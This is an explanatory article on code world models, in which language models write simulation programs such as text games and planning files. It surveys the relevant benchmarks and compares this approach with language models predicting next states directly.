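# Language models as writers of simulations: world models expressed as code

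## What is a world model, and what changes when it is written as code?

A world model is anything that predicts how a situation will change, usually in response to an action. The idea is older than machine learning, and *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects it with philosophical accounts of mental models going back to 1943. In artificial intelligence, the term is most closely associated with reinforcement learning, where an agent (a system that chooses actions) learns by trial and error what brings it reward. An agent with a world model can try an action in the model before risking it in the actual environment.

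Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, can provide a world model in two ways. One can describe a situation to the language model and ask what happens next, or ask it to write a program that simulates the situation and then run the program. A world model written as a program by a language model is called a code world model. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) and *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) proposed the approach independently, and the second paper introduced the name. Researchers have since tried it on board and card games, household tasks, Atari games, robot arms and websites.

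### State, action and transition

Take a kitchen with a closed fridge and milk inside. The *state* is the full list of facts that the simulation keeps track of at one moment: here, whether the fridge is open and where the milk is. An *action* is something the agent can do, such as opening the fridge. The *transition function* f takes a state s and an action a and returns the next state s':

s' = f(s, a)

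This is the deterministic case, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the more general case, in which the next state also depends on random noise and the model gives a probability p(s' | s, a) for each possible next state.

An *observation* is what the agent can see of the state. An agent facing a closed fridge sees the door but not the milk inside. If the agent can see everything, the observation is the same as the state. A *reward* is a number that scores a step, such as 1 for the step in which the agent picks up the milk and 0 for any other. *Termination* is the signal that the episode is over.

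One Python function usually returns all of this. Gymnasium's *Env*, a widely used class for practice environments, has a function `step()` that takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward and whether the episode has ended. Another function, `reset()`, restores a starting state. Dainese and colleagues ask the language model for a class with nearly the same interface. For board and card games, *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) also requires a function that returns the legal moves in each state and one that returns the odds of chance events such as a dice roll.

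The kitchen, without reward and termination, fits in ten lines:

```python
def f(state, action):
    new = dict(state)              # copy the old state
    if action == "open fridge":
        new["fridge_open"] = True
    elif action == "close fridge":
        new["fridge_open"] = False
    elif action == "take milk":
        if state["fridge_open"] and state["milk"] == "fridge":
            new["milk"] = "hand"
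    return new
```

At the start `fridge_open` is `False` and `milk` is `"fridge"`. Taking the milk now returns the state unchanged. Opening the fridge and then taking the milk puts the milk in the hand. The open fridge is a *precondition*, a fact that must hold before the action has its effect. Here is the same program without it:

```python
def f(state, action):
    new = dict(state)
    if action == "open fridge":
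        new["fridge_open"] = True
    elif action == "close fridge":
        new["fridge_open"] = False
    elif action == "take milk":
        if state["milk"] == "fridge":     # works through a closed door
            new["milk"] = "hand"
    return new
```

This world model is wrong, but it runs without an error message. The kitchen has four possible states and three actions, so there are twelve combinations to predict, and the two programs agree on eleven. They differ only when someone reaches for milk in a closed fridge. If the only available record comes from breakfasts at which everyone opened the fridge first, the faulty program's *transition accuracy*, the share of recorded steps it predicts correctly, is 100%.

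Language models make this kind of mistake in practice. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm with two links, whose state lists both the joint angles and the position of the fingertip. The angles determine where the fingertip is. But every earlier code-writing method in the comparison, with each of three language models, produced programs that updated the fingertip's x and y coordinates independently of the angles. These programs usually ran and often fitted the data for single steps. Better constants could not fix them, because the code did not link the fingertip's position to the angles.

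### Planners

A planner is an algorithm that tries out action sequences inside a world model and picks a good one. With the correct kitchen model, it finds the plan "open fridge, take milk". The faulty model leads it to the shorter plan "take milk", which fails in a real kitchen.

Monte Carlo tree search is a planner that samples possible continuations and explores the promising ones more. It averages the results for each branch and adds a bonus for branches it has seldom visited, so that one lucky early result does not keep it from trying the alternatives.

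Dainese and colleagues use tree search twice, first to explore draft programs while the language model is writing, and then to choose actions inside the finished program.

### Where the prediction happens

In the older kind of learned world model, a neural network compresses its observations into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns from experience to predict the next list from the current one and an action. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) names the Dreamer series as an influential example. No number in a latent state is labelled "fridge open". What the network has learned about fridges is spread across its weights, and correcting it generally requires more data and more training.

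A language model can also make the predictions itself, in text. Before clicking, WebDreamer, an agent for tasks on websites, has a language model describe the page that each candidate click would bring up and then score these descriptions. The main advantage is an open vocabulary, so nobody has to decide in advance that milk can go sour or that a shop can run out of a product. However, every imagined step requires another call to a large network, and errors build up over long sequences.

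With a code world model, the language model finishes its work before prediction starts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) base their survey of the field, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, on whether the next state is computed by the language model's own forward pass (one run of the network over its input) or by executed code. When code computes it, they call the language model the author of the world model.

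A world model written as code gives the same result every time it runs on the same state and action. If a simulation needs chance, the code can introduce it at a marked place. In the games of Lehrach and colleagues, for example, every function is deterministic, and dice and cards are the moves of an extra player called chance. Errors repeat too, so the faulty kitchen lets the milk through the door on every run.

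Speed is the most clearly measured gain from writing a world model as code. Dainese and colleagues timed GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, as it predicted next observations directly, and compared this with one call of the program's `step()` function. For CartPole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart with a state of four numbers, the language model took 2.2 seconds and the program took 0.00005 seconds. For Humanoid, a simulated body with a state of 376 numbers, the language model took 146.7 seconds and the program took 0.0001 seconds. A language model has to write out every number piece by piece, so it takes longer when the state is larger.

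Planning multiplies the difference in speed because each decision requires many simulated steps. The tree search in the same experiments ran 25 simulations per decision, each with a trial run of up to 100 actions, for a total of up to 2,500 steps. At the CartPole speeds, that takes an eighth of a second in code and about an hour and a half through the language model. Newer models run at different speeds, but no plausible improvement closes a gap of more than four orders of magnitude. A fast program can still be inaccurate, however, and the best Humanoid program that GPT-4 Turbo wrote reached an accuracy of only 0.43.

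Writing the program also costs something, though ideally only once per world. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports spending about two dollars on language models for all its experiments, which include tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) calls the cost substantial when agents repeatedly write, repair and query their simulators. These findings can both be true, since the rules of Connect Four are short and well known.

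People can also read and edit a world model written as code. The programs that GPT-4 Turbo wrote for Dainese and colleagues were 33 to 94 lines long, which a person can read in a few minutes. Anyone who knows Python can find the missing fridge condition and restore it in one line. Adding an oven takes one more variable and one more branch. Tang and colleagues report that their agent carries knowledge from one environment to another by editing its code. But someone has to read the program, because it can look reasonable and fit the data while getting the mechanism wrong, as the fingertip error shows. Dainese and colleagues advise that a human expert check generated code before any use.

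Writing a world model as code requires, above all, choosing its variables. The kitchen program has no variable for time or temperature, so milk left out of the fridge stays fresh forever, and running the program will not reveal the omission. Dainese and colleagues gave their language models a written manual for each environment, between 47 and 204 lines long, that documents the key variables. They note that such a manual may be missing for worlds known only through images. Later systems get the variables from other tools. *Mind-Studio* (2026) starts from a list of game objects extracted from the screen or memory of Atari games, and turns the objects' states into program variables and their behaviour into branches and arithmetic. *VisualPatchWorld* converts video frames into scene graphs, which are lists of objects and their relations, using the simulator's internal data, computer-vision software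 or a model that reads images. The choice of variables then depends on the extraction step, and the program will lack any object that step overlooks.

Li and colleagues conclude from this that code suits worlds whose rules are fixed and expressible, such as games and software tools. Where the outcome depends on broad knowledge, as in everyday common sense, they hold that the dynamics cannot be hand-coded and that a language model has to make the predictions itself. This division is hard to dispute for games, but it may be too hasty for everyday life, because "hand-coded" suggests a human programmer, and a language model can write many more rules than a person would. The fridge rule was easy to write as code. How much of the rest of a household can be coded is an empirical question, and experiments in which language models write small text games bear directly on it. Li and colleagues also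 regard combining the two approaches, with code for the firm rules and a language model for the rest, as possible and little explored.

### Forms the program can take

The examples so far are in plain Python, but a language model can express a transition function in several other ways.

- A Python class keeps the state in variables and changes it in a `step()` function or a close relative. For games, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) asks for five methods: apply an action, list the legal actions, name the player to move, pay out rewards and show each player what that player may see.
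- Planning-language operators, usually in PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language, from 1998), state each action as preconditions and effects. "Take milk" would have the preconditions that the fridge is open and the milk is in it, and the effect that the milk is in the hand. *PDDLGym* (2020) turns such files into Python environments. As Dainese and colleagues point out, the actions are high-level ones, and a robot would need a separate controller to carry them out.
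- A probabilistic program contains random draws, so that repeated runs give a spread of outcomes. One line could turn the milk sour with probability 0.1.
- A physics-engine script describes bodies, joints and forces and leaves the motion to existing software such as MuJoCo. The programs in the experiments of Dainese and colleagues had no engine to call, and the paper proposes access to one as a remedy for their weak results on complex physical tasks.
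- A numerical solver advances equations in small steps of time. For a falling ball it repeats v ← v − gΔt and h ← h + vΔt, where v is the upward velocity, h the height, g the acceleration due to gravity and Δt the length of the step.

Li and colleagues add two forms from software. One is web-page code that draws the next screen of an application. The other is a finite-state machine, a diagram of all the pages of a site and the clicks that lead between them.

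### Other uses of the name

"World model" is a loose term. Chu and colleagues observe that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its images look, while a reinforcement-learning researcher may judge it by whether it helps an agent act. The term "code world model" has further meanings of its own.

In September 2025 Meta released a language model called Code World Model. The report by its FAIR CodeGen Team, *CWM* (2025), describes a network with 32 billion parameters, trained in part on records of running Python code, including more than 120 million traced functions. In these records, an action is a line of Python and an observation is the contents of the local variables. *Debugging Code World Models* (Rahmani, 2026) gives the example of a function that adds 1 to its input and receives the number 3. Without running the code, the model has to predict, line by line, that x is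 3, that y is then 4 and that the function returns 4. Here the program is the world and the neural network is the world model, which reverses the arrangement of Dainese and colleagues. The survey *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) uses "code world modelling" in Meta's sense. Rahmani's introduction lists the game programs of Lehrach and colleagues among work whose environment is program execution, although their environment is a card or board game.

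*Code World Model* (Chen, Lin and Zhang, August 2026) presents a system that is closer to the original idea. It divides the state into an executable part, which code maintains, and a visual part, which a video-generating network supplies. If a player kills the ruler of a city, a coding agent (a language model that writes and revises software) decides what should follow, such as a state of emergency, and changes the rules for patrols and factions to match. The code then moves the guards and resolves the fights without calling the agent at every step. It also draws a crude video of simple shapes from the updated state, which the video network turns into detailed pictures. The agent can thus revise the transition function while the world is running, whereas the kitchen program stays the same until somebody repairs it. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the video network on five hours of gameplay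 and call their evidence preliminary. Their examples mainly show that the pictures follow the shapes, so it remains unclear whether the city's politics would develop sensibly over a long game.

By November 2026, *BWM-Forge* (2026) had grouped WorldCoder, the game programs of Lehrach and colleagues, and the video system of Chen and colleagues under the heading "Code World Model". This grouping is reasonable because in all three, a language model writes code that computes how the state changes. Meta's model instead does that computation in the network.

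## How does writing a simulation differ from answering questions about the world?

Someone who asks a language model what happens when a glass falls on a stone floor wants one outcome for one situation, and "it breaks" is a good answer. They have already said that the floor is stone, and implied that the glass is whole and that nobody catches it.

A language model that writes a simulation of a kitchen has to specify what actions do before anyone asks about them, because users may try them in any order. Its program needs a result for dropping a glass on a carpet, dropping a glass that is already broken, and dropping a glass full of milk, which also leaves milk on the floor. It has to rule out dropping a glass that nobody is holding. Once a glass is broken, the program must also change the results of other actions, so that users can no longer pour milk into the glass but can sweep it up.

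Prediction falls between answering questions and simulating. A predictor computes a single step. A simulator chains steps, and Chu and colleagues also require that the sequence depend on the actions taken and follow the laws of the domain. A language model can answer the question about the glass correctly and still fail as a simulator, for instance if the glass is whole again three steps later.

### Counting the cases

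Suppose a program describes a kitchen with ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether the fridge is open and whether the milk is in it. Each fact doubles the number of possible states, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. With twenty possible actions, there are 1,024 × 20 = 20,480 combinations of state and action, and the program must return the right next state for each. An eleventh fact doubles the number of combinations to 40,960. There are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible sequences of five actions.

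A program covers these cases with general rules instead of listing them one by one. A rule for taking the milk checks whether the fridge is open and whether the milk is in it, and that one rule decides all 1,024 cases in which somebody reaches for milk. Twenty short rules can therefore cover the whole kitchen. But one mistake in a rule can make many cases wrong, whereas a wrong answer to a single question affects only that answer. If the milk rule omits the fridge door, it gives the wrong result in every state where the milk is in a closed fridge, which is a quarter of 1,024, or 256. These faulty cases are also easy to overlook because they make up only 1.25% of the 20,480. A tester who tried a hundred combinations at random would miss all of them about 28% of the time.

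A program also needs exact values where an answer in words can stay vague. In *World Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on small worlds whose correct outcomes had been computed by a program. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed and invented changes. In one condition, the models received only brief verbal descriptions of the processes at work. They scored between 0.28 and 0.50 for predicting which rules would take effect, but between 0.03 and 0.15 for predicting which facts would change and to what values. The descriptions left some details open, so no model could have worked out every value. Someone writing a simulation often lacks such details too, and has to choose a number anyway.

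### What an action leaves alone

Most actions change very little. Opening the fridge has no effect on the oven, the floor or the glass. Stating everything that an action does *not* change is an old difficulty in artificial intelligence, known as the frame problem. The kitchen program in the previous section deals with it in its first line, which copies the old state. Each rule then overwrites only the facts it mentions. Leaving the other facts unchanged can be wrong, as with the milk that never goes sour, but it takes no extra work and never alters a fact by accident.

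A language model that writes out each next state in full has to restate every fact, and it can get any of them wrong. The larger the state, the more it has to restate. Li and colleagues note in their survey that the text description of a web page can run to thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), while a typical click changes only a few elements. Many systems therefore have the language model write only the changes, and some then use ordinary code to apply them to the old state.

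### The language model as simulator

In 2024, researchers measured how well a language model can stand in for a simulation program. Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, built a dataset called ByteSized32-State-Prediction from 31 text games. People had written each game to illustrate a scientific or everyday idea, such as mixing paint or running a bath. (The games belong to ByteSized32, a corpus made for testing whether language models can write such games themselves.)

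The researchers modified each game to record its complete state at every step, including all objects (10.4 on average) and their properties. They followed a successful playthrough of each game and added every valid action one step away from it, which produced 76,369 transitions. They drew 2,954 of these for the test, taking up to ten that changed something and ten that changed nothing for each action verb.

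GPT-4 had to write the next state of a game. It received the true current state, the action, one or two worked examples from another game and, in most conditions, the game's rules. Either an expert had written the rules or GPT-4 had derived them from the game's source code. The experiment separated changes that the action causes directly from changes that the environment then causes by itself. For example, turning on a sink makes the tap run, and the cup under the tap then fills with water whatever the person does next.

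When something changed, GPT-4 predicted the whole next state correctly in at most 59.9% of cases. It predicted direct effects correctly in up to 77.1% of cases, but changes caused by the environment in only 49.7%. When it had to predict both at once, it often left out environmental changes that it predicted correctly when asked only about those. GPT-4 handled most yes-or-no properties well. Its errors were concentrated in properties that require arithmetic or background knowledge, such as a temperature or a camera's aperture. Given the rules, it correctly predicted the score and whether the game was over in 92.1% of cases, compared with 61.5% without them.

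The cases in which nothing changed show that restating the full state introduces errors. A program that left the state unchanged would get all of these cases right, but GPT-4, writing out the full state under the expert's rules, got only 63.5% right. When it listed only the changes, its accuracy on these cases rose to 73.9%, but its accuracy on cases with a change fell from 59.9% to 51.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the list of changes was a more complicated format to produce. Newer results more clearly favour listing only the changes. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, compared the two formats on 500 examples from ScienceWorld, a text environment of elementary science tasks. Listing changes raised the F1 score for facts from 0.499 to 0.556 with a small model, Qwen3-4B, and from 0.597 to 0.625 with GPT-5.2.

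The 2024 experiment also compared GPT-4 with people. Four of the paper's authors predicted transitions in the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst. They were right 80% of the time, against about 50% for GPT-4. In a game about taking a photograph, people scored 83% and GPT-4 scored zero, but in one about clean energy people got only half right. The results show that people could predict most of the transitions GPT-4 got wrong. They do not estimate the general gap between people and GPT-4, because the researchers had chosen hard games and picked the transitions so that GPT-4 would get roughly half of them right.

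In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) used the same data with a much smaller network of 1.5 billion parameters. They first trained it on 4,237 correct worked solutions from a larger model. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a program computed the reward by comparing each prediction with the true next state. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | Something changes | Nothing changes | All cases |
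|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | 0.08 | 11.98 | 7.11 |
| After worked solutions | 24.21 | 38.88 | 32.87 |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.80 | 83.66 | 63.24 |
| GPT-4 | 51.60 | 73.90 | 64.76 |

The figures imply that nothing changes in about 59% of the test cases, so a one-line program that always returned the old state would score about 59%. In the last column, a small trained network beat that by four percentage points and nearly matched GPT-4. Most of its gain from reinforcement learning came from recognising when nothing happens, and it remained far behind GPT-4 on actual changes.

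*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which has the same first two authors as the survey, reports much higher scores. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on recorded play from five text environments, and counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the environment's reply. The model scored 99.87% in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and 98.60% in ScienceWorld. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the tested models without this training, scored 77.04% in ALFWorld and 73.08% in ScienceWorld, even with three examples in the prompt.

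The scores of about 99% depend on favourable conditions. In both environments the model received a full description of the starting state, including things an ordinary player could not see. Accuracy was 70.60% in TextWorld, which does not expose its complete starting state, though some misses were only differences in wording. It was 79.05% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48.90% on a collection of software tools with open-ended replies. The training data matter even more for the comparison with code. The researchers collected 40,000 recorded games for each of the three structured environments, and every reply in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld came from a program that people had already written. The result shows that a network can learn to imitate an existing simulator almost perfectly. It does not help someone who needs to simulate a process that has no simulator, which is when writing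 one would be most useful.

### How errors compound

A simulator has to get many steps right in a row, so small differences in accuracy near 100% matter a great deal. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance of getting fifty steps right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. That chance is 49% at the ScienceWorld accuracy of 98.60%, and 94% at the ALFWorld accuracy of 99.87%. In 2024, Wang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4, at 59.9% accuracy per step, had a less than 1% chance of getting ten steps right.

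This arithmetic treats every error as fatal, but many are not. If the model misdescribes a lamp, an agent looking for milk can still succeed. In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues let agents carry out tasks inside the fine-tuned model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in ALFWorld, and 91% as often in ScienceWorld. In WebShop the figure was 67%, mainly because the model could not reproduce the shop's varied search results. For GPT-4o, the agent they tested with real search results supplied at the start, the figure rose from 56% to nearly 100%.

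The quality of these simulations also depended on which agent was acting in them. The training games were played by GPT-4o, a fairly capable agent. When the weaker GPT-4o-mini played, the WebShop figure was only 16%. The authors attribute this to weaker agents taking actions that lead away from the situations in the training data. A correct rule in a program, by contrast, holds however well the agent plays. In a separate experiment in ScienceWorld, training on games from four different agents raised the figure for GPT-4o-mini from 49% to 81%, so more varied training games can partly correct the problem.

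Other errors persist. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how each predicted state becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so a small mistake affects everything after it. Planning makes this worse, since a planner may choose an action sequence that looks good only because the world model is wrong about it.

Wang, Gao and colleagues measured the decline in a 2026 study of long sequences. When a model predicted each step from its own previous predictions, its facts in ScienceWorld scored 94.45 out of 100 after one step and 73.66 after ten. GPT-5.2's score fell from 82.13 to 68.21. The researchers also planted a false fact, a loss of $5,000 a week, in the state of a simulated company. With step-by-step prediction, this lowered the score by between 8 and 14 points at every distance from one to ten steps. An irrelevant false fact had almost no effect. In the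 researchers' own method, the language model lists the changes for all ten steps in a single pass, and code applies them to the state. With this method, the planted fact lowered the score by 1.7 points on average, and the ScienceWorld score after ten steps was 89.38.

*World Agent* found a similar decline in models from 2026, several of them the lighter "Flash" versions. With explicit rules but no feedback, F1 fell from 0.68 near the start of a prediction to 0.44 at its end. With only brief descriptions, it fell from 0.27 to 0.04. When the models received the true state after each step, it fell only from 0.43 to 0.39, even without the explicit rules. No model scored above 0.25 when predicting the world 48 time units ahead. Chen and colleagues had the exact answers because a program ran the same rules forward without error.

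Errors can also compound in programs. A slightly wrong constant in a numerical simulation can push the result further off at every step. But an error in code is in a fixed place, so 99% accuracy means something different for a program than for a language model. A language model may make a mistake at any step, while a program with one faulty rule is right on every step that doesn't use that rule, however long the sequence, and fails whenever the fault is triggered.

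### Actions that no programmer foresaw

A language model handles unexpected actions better than a program does. *World Agent* gives the example of a courier who carries a card to a gate so that a guard can open it, but who might try to climb the gate instead. If the game's program has no rule for climbing, nothing happens, whereas a language model can describe the climb, the guard's reaction and a torn coat. The kitchen program also fails on actions it has no rule for. The action "drink milk" matches none of its conditions, so it returns the old state, which looks exactly like a prediction that drinking has no effect. A better program would return an error message, but it still could not work out what follows from the action.

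A language model acting as the simulator can change the rules of the world when given an instruction in plain English. The Qwen Team, in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), trained language models on more than ten million recorded interactions with seven kinds of software environment, including web pages, Android phones and the command line. One example instruction describes a computer with only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, on which a large software package must download normally and then fail during unpacking. In a hand-written simulator, somebody would first have to write code to track disk space.

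When a language model improvises what happens next, its continuation is plausible but not necessarily correct. Later events must also stay consistent with what it made up. If a coat tears on a gate, the coat must still be torn an hour later, and a model that only writes text has to carry that fact through every later step.

### Code for the state, a language model for the text

Some systems divide the work so that each side does what it is good at. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Web World Models*, split the state into a part c that code maintains and a part w that a language model writes. For each action a, the code computes

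c' = f(c, a)

and the language model then writes w' on the basis of c'. The code holds things like inventories, positions and locked doors. The language model supplies descriptions and dialogue, and it cannot unlock a door by mentioning that it is open.

In one demonstration, a visitor travels between invented planets. Code computes each planet's position and physical type from its coordinates, and the language model writes a briefing in a fixed format, with separate fields for details such as terrain and hazards. A number derived from the coordinates fixes the model's random choices, so a returning visitor finds the same description without the program storing it in a database. If the language model is unavailable, the program fills in a prepared template. Because the description depends only on the place, it cannot record what a visitor did there, so the code has to record any lasting change,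 such as a burned bridge.

Another demonstration, the sandbox game *AI Alchemy*, lets the language model extend the rules. Grains of material fall, flow and react. When two materials meet and the program has no rule for them, it requests one from the language model, stores the reply and applies it from then on. For example, fire and living matter might produce ash, and ash and water a nutrient mud on which new life grows. The transition function gains rules as players need them, so nobody has to foresee every combination. A card game in the same collection instead limits the model to effect codes that the program can already execute. If a player wishes for a fireball that also freezes the enemy, the model translates the wish into those codes.

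The fixed formats catch replies with missing or malformed fields, but not false rules in the right format. If the language model generates a rule that water and sand make fire, the program will store that reaction and repeat it. Feng and colleagues present working demonstrations but do not measure how often the generated rules are sensible.

*World Agent* tests a related arrangement, in which code stores the state and a language model must update it to follow a story. The models carried out between 69% and 81% of the required events and preparations, but satisfied only 51% to 74% of the required relations between events, such as their order and causes. For instance, a gate might end up open although nobody had handed the guard the card. The code kept the record of the state intact but did not check whether each change had a proper cause. The models averaged 68% success on causal relations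 when Chen and colleagues supplied the objects and their capabilities, and 36% when the models received only a map and had to build the rest of the world themselves.

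## Can a language model write a simulation of an everyday task?

Unlike chess, heating milk has no written rules. Someone simulating it has to specify that a pot can hold milk, that a stove heats only what is on it, and how fast the temperature rises. A short description of the task leaves most of this out, so a language model writing the simulation has to supply the missing details.

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2023) ran the first direct test of this ability in *BYTESIZED32*, a year before much the same team tested GPT-4 itself as a simulator. They wrote 32 text games about tasks such as boiling water, loading a dishwasher and applying a bandage. The games average 618 lines of Python, and an expert needs about 13 actions to complete one. They then asked GPT-4 to write games about tasks outside this collection.

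### The template

All 32 games have the same structure. A general class for objects has two main subclasses: containers, which can open, close and hold things, and devices, which can be switched on and off. A dishwasher is both. The main class, `TextGame`, has functions that set up the starting world, list every valid action in the current state, carry out an action and calculate the score. `step()`, which carries out the action, returns a sentence describing the result. The scoring function also records whether the player has won or lost.

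Each game begins with a task specification. It names the goal, the objects and actions that the task requires, and any distractors, which are unhelpful objects or actions. It also outlines a solution. The specification for heating a baby's milk includes a stove, pot, fridge and thermometer. The milk has a temperature, which the stove raises and the fridge lowers at each time step. Drinking the milk is listed as a distractor. The specification does not include any numbers or the conditions under which each action works. GPT-4 therefore received the main variables and had to write the rules that connect them.

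The researchers paired each of the 16 new specifications with six example games, three that had something in common with the new task and three that had as little as possible. GPT-4 therefore had 96 games to write, and it saw one complete example for each. Without an example, it wrote simpler games that lacked a consistent interface, so no automatic test could have handled them all.

An example game could provide much of the design for a new one. For one new task, GPT-4 received a game about using sunscreen to prevent sunburn and wrote one about using repellent to prevent mosquito bites. The player applies the repellent, walks to the forest, picks an apple and puts it in a box at home. The new game works from start to finish.

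### How the researchers scored the games

*Technical validity* means the program runs. A test script set up each game and tried sequences of up to three actions, with at most 100 actions per verb at each step. A game counted as runnable only if none of these sequences caused an error.

*Specification compliance* means the game contains what the specification requires. GPT-4 read the code and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the game has a sink. Its answers sometimes varied, so the researchers asked each question 31 times and took the majority answer.

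*Physical reality alignment* is the share of short playthroughs that make physical sense. The script collected sequences of up to three actions and sampled 100 per game, with equal numbers ending in each verb. GPT-4 read each playthrough and accepted or rejected it as a whole. It rejected playthroughs in which, for example, the player took a banana out of a closed fridge or the game produced an error message. The measure covers only actions that a game offers, so a kitchen game does not score lower if its milk never goes sour.

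*Winnability* means that some sequence of actions reaches the goal. One person played every game, and so did an agent based on GPT-4.

To check GPT-4's judgements against those of people, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If two judges would agree half the time by chance and actually agree 95% of the time, κ is 0.9. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance.

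GPT-4's ratings agreed closely with people's on whether the games made physical sense (κ = 0.89, on 200 playthroughs) and whether they included the required objects (0.96). Agreement was lower on required actions (0.75), distractors (0.50) and winnability (0.43). Agreement on winnability was low because the GPT-4 agent played poorly. It won 17 of the 96 games, while the human player won 36. In 16 others it stopped after wrongly classifying the task as finished, and in 34 it classified the task as impossible. The remaining 29 crashed. Wang and colleagues therefore used the human results for winnability.

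### What GPT-4 got right and wrong

When a game failed the technical checks, GPT-4 received its code and the error message and rewrote the whole program, up to three times. This is the simplest form of refinement, since nobody compared the games with observations of real kitchens. The table shows the results for all 96 games.

| Measure | Before refinement | After up to three rounds |
|---|---|---|
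| Starts without error | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Lists valid actions without error | 80.2% | 88.5% |
| Runnable | 28.1% | 57.3% |
| Has the required objects | 100% | 100% |
| Has the required actions | 93.8% | 93.8% |
| Has the required distractors | 21.9% | 18.8% |
| Playthroughs that make physical sense | 43% | 51% |
| Winnable by a person | 30.2% | 37.5% |

Refinement raised the number of runnable games from 27 to 55. GPT-4 repaired errors such as a missing space in `def step`, a call to a function that did not exist and a variable used before it had a value. Before refinement, people could win 29 games even though only 27 were runnable, so at least two winnable games had a bug off the winning path.

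The physical score rose by eight points, mostly because fewer games crashed. GPT-4 got no feedback about physical mistakes from the interpreter's messages. Every playthrough that ends in an error counts as physically wrong, so a game that fails at the start scores zero. Refinement reduced the number of games scoring zero from 25 to 16. Among the games scoring above zero, the average rose from 58% (71 games) to 62% (80 games). If the nine additional games had averaged 58% and the others had not improved, the overall score would still have risen from 43% to about 48%. Repaired crashes may also explain some of the remaining gain, because a game that fails only in some places also loses points for its errors.

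Some of the remaining faults are obvious. In a game about burying treasure, the player had to put the soil back into the hole before the treasure. In another, the player could carry water without a container. Wang and colleagues presume that GPT-4's training data contained the relevant facts but that the model failed to turn them into rules. When GPT-4 judged the games, it often rejected behaviour that it had programmed itself.

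A game about a vending machine had a different kind of fault. Chips cost a dollar and chocolate two dollars, but the room contained only 41 cents (a quarter, a dime, a nickel and a penny), so it was impossible to buy either snack. The machine counted the coins correctly and rightly refused to sell. Because each rule was sensible, no check of individual actions would reveal the problem.

The low figure for distractors is less reliable. It comes from GPT-4's reading of the code, and human raters found the required distractors in 37.5% of the games, twice as many as GPT-4 did. The generated games were simpler than the originals, with 77% as much code on average.

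Code Llama, a weaker open model with 34 billion parameters, wrote runnable games in 20.8% of cases both before and after three rounds of refinement. It sometimes described the correct fix but returned the program without it. People could win only 4.2% of its games.

### A shared library

Every file in the original games repeats the code for containers, devices and other common parts. For *ByteSized32Refactored*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) moved this code into a shared library with seven base classes, including one for substances. This cut the collection from 20,000 lines to 10,000. They then had GPT-4o write games in both styles.

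In the original style, 49% of GPT-4o's games were runnable at first and 82% after three rounds of refinement, well above the results for GPT-4. Games that used the shared library were less often runnable, at 55% after two rounds compared with 80% in the original style. But more of the library games were winnable after refinement, 54% compared with 34%. Wang, Sun and colleagues suggest that the library makes the code harder to reason about but gives the finished games better underlying logic. The larger share of winnable games fits this explanation, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the library from that of the other changes to the code.

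The physical scores in this study were very low, at about 15% in both styles after refinement. In the same paper, GPT-4's games averaged 32% after refinement, compared with 51% in the 2023 study. This difference for one model suggests that the scores depend heavily on the evaluation method, so GPT-4o's low scores do not show that it understood kitchens less well than GPT-4 did.

An attempt to use GPT-5 as both writer and judge produced all the games, but the evaluation broke down, partly because GPT-5 returned malformed verdicts and partly because some refinements exceeded a 30-minute limit. Some of the malformed verdicts contradicted each other. GPT-5 rejected one game because the player had to pick up the butter before putting it in a pot, but elsewhere accepted the same requirement as sensible. The instructions for the original measure allow players to move objects without picking them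 up first, so a judge has to decide whether a stricter game is physically wrong or just unnecessarily strict.

### Writing the conditions for an action

A planning language lets researchers check individual rules without playing a game. For *Text2World*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected 103 worlds written in PDDL, a planning language that defines each action by its preconditions and effects. They gave two as examples and tested 16 language models on the other 101. People wrote a description of each world that names its facts and actions but leaves out the preconditions and effects.

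In one of these worlds, a robot moves between places and opens locked doors. According to the description, the robot can unlock a door with a key of a certain shape. The language model has to infer that the robot must hold the key and stand at a connected place, that the key's shape must match the lock, and that the door must be locked. It also has to write the effect: the door is open and no longer locked. The task resembles writing the fridge rule in the kitchen program, but with more conditions.

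A validator first checked whether each PDDL file was formally valid. If it was, Hu, Chen and colleagues compared its preconditions and effects with those of the original and calculated F1 scores. Invalid files scored zero. DeepSeek-R1, the best model, wrote valid files for 72.3% of the worlds and scored 57.6 out of 100 for preconditions and 58.8 for effects. After up to three rounds of correcting errors reported by the validator, 89.1% of its files were valid, and its scores rose to 65.0 and 67.3.

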